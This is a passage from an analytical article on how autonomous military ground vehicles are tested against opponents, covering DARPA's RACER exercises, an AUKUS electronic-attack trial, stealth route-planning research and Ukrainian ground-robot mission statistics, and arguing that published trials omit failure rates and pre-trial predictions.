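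None of these announcements gives an intervention rate, although DARPA had set a target for one. The first-phase target was an average speed of 18 kilometres per hour with no more than one intervention every 2 kilometres. A vehicle that only just met this target would average six interventions on the invented scout's 12-kilometre route. If interventions came at random, it would finish without any about once in 400 missions. The RACER vehicles may have done far better than that, especially in later years, but the published figures do not show whether they did.

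These experiments tested the vehicles against terrain rather than an opposing force. About halfway through the programme, Young told AFCEA that detecting and avoiding enemy forces was a "next-level skill" that would typically need different sensors and algorithms. He also said he had just been somewhere with barbed-wire fences, which the software had no category for. This was a useful discovery from a visit to real terrain, because armies use barbed wire to stop people and vehicles.

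### From the opposing force to Fort Knox

In November 2025, RACER vehicles served in the opposing force during a live exercise at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin. The force's reconnaissance soldiers sent them on long scouting trips with surveillance equipment. Their opponents were the soldiers who had come to train, and who had every reason to find and destroy enemy scouts. Young spoke of robots replacing people who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory, which is about as far as the hypothetical scout has to drive.

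This could have been a good test of the vehicles' resilience, but neither DARPA's own account nor Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports how many vehicles set out, how many arrived, or how many the opposing force spotted or hit. The published assessment is a sergeant's comment that the system was "working very well for what we need it to", which is evidence that soldiers found a use for the vehicles. RACER teams had also tested their software at Fort Irwin in 2022 and 2023, so the ground was familiar.

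A month earlier, engineers at Fort Hood had used the heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. This showed that the vehicle could be used for a dangerous task, but DARPA's account doesn't mention an enemy trying to stop it.

*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a demonstration at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026, in which four vehicles searched for mock targets with the help of satellite images. One climbed a hill while the others waited, and stopped halfway up when it detected a possible target. Two more moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 270 metres away. A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA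 as saying that the operator must approve any engagement.

US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops to find enemy forces. The demonstration showed that the vehicles could search hilly ground as a team and pass a decision to a person. It did not show what would happen if the enemy found the first vehicle before being detected, or jammed the vehicle's link to its operator while it waited for a decision. Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, reported plans for a joint demonstration in North Dakota the same month, but no results had turned up by early December.

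### Trials in which the vehicle was the target

The clearest public example of a resilience trial took place in late 2023 at Cultana, a training area in South Australia. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) describes a joint trial by the three partners in the AUKUS defence pact, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Unarmed British and American robotic vehicles stood in for missile launchers and other vehicles on long-range strike missions. Australian scientists then attacked them electronically, optically and through their navigation. The Australian magazine Contact adds that the optical attacks used lasers, and that the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network.

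Here the attack was the purpose of the trial, and separate teams provided the vehicles and the attackers. Comparing success rates with and without attack would have shown how much of their performance the vehicles retained. The official statement gives no results, so outsiders can't tell whether the vehicles kept most of their performance or almost none. There is good reason for secrecy, since a list of the attacks that worked would be useful to an enemy.

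The second example is a demonstration by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the Army Research Laboratory, described in APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors*. A team of robots had to reach a target location without being detected by opposing forces. The robots started with limited information about the terrain and the threats, and updated their plans as they learned more. They arrived undetected. APL does not report how many attempts the robots made, and a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

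*Stratified Topological Autonomy for Long-Range Coordination (STALC)* (Duggan, Goertz and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the planning software behind the demonstration. The software starts with a terrain map and the expected positions of observers, and works out how visible each spot is from those positions. It treats well-hidden areas as stops and finds the least visible path between each pair. It then chooses routes for the whole team, favouring those on which one robot can watch over another.

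In field experiments in a forest and an urban area, the "observer" was a camera at the position the planner had been given. Duggan and colleagues scored each team's protection as

*M* = average over robots of (*d*(watched) + *d*(formation) + *d*(cover)) / *D*

where *D* is the distance a robot drove. The three other distances are how far it drove while a teammate watched over it, while it was in formation and while it was hidden from the observer. The maximum is 3. In the forest, two robots scored 1.78 with a plan that included driving in formation and 1.65 when they took turns to watch over each other. A robot on its own scored 0.85.

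Robots can score high without staying hidden. Two robots that drove the whole way in formation, in full view of the observer, would score at least 1, which is what a lone robot would score if it were never visible. The lone robot's actual score is the most informative because, without teammates, it could earn points only for cover. Its score therefore means that it was hidden for 85% of its route and visible for 15%. On the invented scout's route, 15% would be 1.8 kilometres, or seven and a half minutes in view at normal speed. A soldier might not notice the robot in that time, but the camera's view alone cannot show whether that would happen.

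The planner also had the observer's position. When Duggan and colleagues moved the observer, the hidden areas and the best routes changed considerably. An enemy who guesses that the robots expect an observer on the hill can put one in the valley instead. The later demonstration comes closer to this problem because the robots had to update their plans, so the missing run counts are more regrettable.

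### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots face an enemy who is not bound by exercise rules. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* calls the front a test range for such vehicles, but conditions there are not controlled, and nearly all the figures come from one side's officials, soldiers and manufacturers.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 7,500 robot missions in January 2026 and over 14,000 in May, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026) puts the ministry's total for the year at over 66,000 by 12 August. That total is hard to reconcile with the earlier counts, because the year's missions had already passed 50,000 by 10 June and at May's pace would have approached 80,000 by mid-August. Either the robots ran far fewer missions in the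 summer or the counts use different definitions. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) gives more than 100,000 missions by 20 August, which may include earlier years.

None of these totals comes with a failure rate. Ukraine also has a system that verifies completed missions and awards points that units can exchange for equipment, so units have a stronger reason to document successes than failures. The evidence on failure consists of scattered reports:

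- One Ukrainian officer estimated that robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions, because of Russian drones and rough ground, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.
- The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.
- Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to rescue one trapped soldier. The seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre mission.
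- One unit used a single robot for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move.

These reports describe very different conditions, and each probably attracted attention because it was unusual. Calculating the brigade's loss rate would require knowing how many missions it ran. In May 2026, 230 units ran about 14,000 missions, or roughly two a day each. A brigade that loses two to five robots a day must be running many more missions than that or losing nearly every robot it sends out.

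Even a reliable loss rate would partly reflect what commanders are willing to risk. Sending a seventh robot after losing six makes sense if robots are cheap and a soldier's life is at stake. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, notes that many American ground vehicles are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys, so an American commander might not send a second after losing the first. Losses also depend on how well crews plan missions, and Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that many units receive robots without much idea of how to do this.

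Claims about benefits need the same care. Bidochko describes a 2024 Ukrainian General Staff model that estimated systematic use of ground robots could reduce soldier losses in supported units by up to 30%. The Modern War Institute, however, presents a reduction of up to 30% as already achieved.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the robots are remotely operated. Bidochko cites a manufacturer's estimate that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Many others can follow a set path or avoid a simple obstacle, but people make the important decisions.

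Some dangers, such as mines and drones that can detect a warm engine, are the same whoever drives. Bidochko also reports that vehicles that do well on Ukrainian test ranges often encounter their hardest terrain for the first time in combat. Good results in field trials, as in simulators, may therefore not predict performance in combat.

Radio link failures are much less informative about autonomous vehicles, which could keep driving without the link. Many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 kilometres, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through dangerous ground, and losing the video can leave a robot stranded in a crater. But a human operator may recognise a freshly dug ditch or a suspicious pile of branches that driving software would misjudge. Remotely driven robots can therefore fail more or less often than autonomous ones on the same route, and the Ukrainian figures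 do not show which.

The reports are more useful for designing a realistic adversary than for predicting a success rate. The invented scout faces observers and a jammer but no mines or attack drones, so its simulated enemy is less dangerous than the one robots face in Ukraine. Its 90-minute time limit may also be unrealistic. In March 2026, a Ukrainian robot took about 12 hours to drive roughly 12 kilometres to a casualty and the same distance back. A drone hit it and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived. A trip that slow would count as a failure in the invented mission.

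### What live trials leave unmeasured

Organisers run live trials mostly to discover uses and problems, and small trials can be good at that. Jason Gregory, RACER's deputy programme manager, said the aim at Fort Knox was to find potential uses and technical challenges. Peter Shoubridge, an Australian defence scientist, said of the Cultana trial that seeing how vehicles react to attack helps engineers improve them. RACER returned to the field roughly every six months, so teams could repair what had failed and try again somewhere harder. One encounter with barbed wire can reveal a gap that thousands of simulated runs would not have shown, and soldiers may find uses that engineers had not considered.

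Measuring how often a vehicle fails takes many more runs. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) compares four versions of off-road navigation software in five real-world experiments. The full version needed two interventions in total, compared with six for the same method with less training data, eight for an earlier method and 16 for the simplest version. The difference between two and 16 is almost certainly not chance, but the difference between two and six could easily be. If two equally good versions split eight interventions at random, a given version would get two or fewer about 14% of the time.

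An opposing force makes runs even slower. Each of the invented scout's missions can take 90 minutes, after which the vehicle has to drive back and both sides have to reset. At three missions a day, two working weeks would allow 30 missions. If the vehicle succeeded in 63% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 80%. The opposing force would also have had only 30 chances to learn how to beat the vehicle, whereas a real enemy may have months.

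The players are also more cooperative than an enemy, since they may hesitate to damage an expensive prototype. In a large exercise, their main job is to train other soldiers, so they will not stage the same ambush several times for the vehicle's testers.

Selective publication adds another bias. A reader who relied on the public accounts would conclude that autonomous vehicles hardly ever fail against an opponent. Organisers could correct this by publishing the number of missions attempted and completed, and could avoid revealing any weaknesses by not saying which attacks caused the failures.

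None of these accounts includes a simulated prediction made before the trial, so even a full set of results would be little help in judging whether the simulators were right. Recording a prediction would take almost no effort, but a predicted success rate is not enough. If the invented scout's testers predicted 69%, any result from 16 to 25 successes in 30 missions would be consistent with it. They should also record where and why they expect the vehicle to fail. If they expect observers on the track to cause most of the failures, and half of the actual failures involve barbed wire, they will have learned that the simulator left out something important, even if the success rate matches the prediction.
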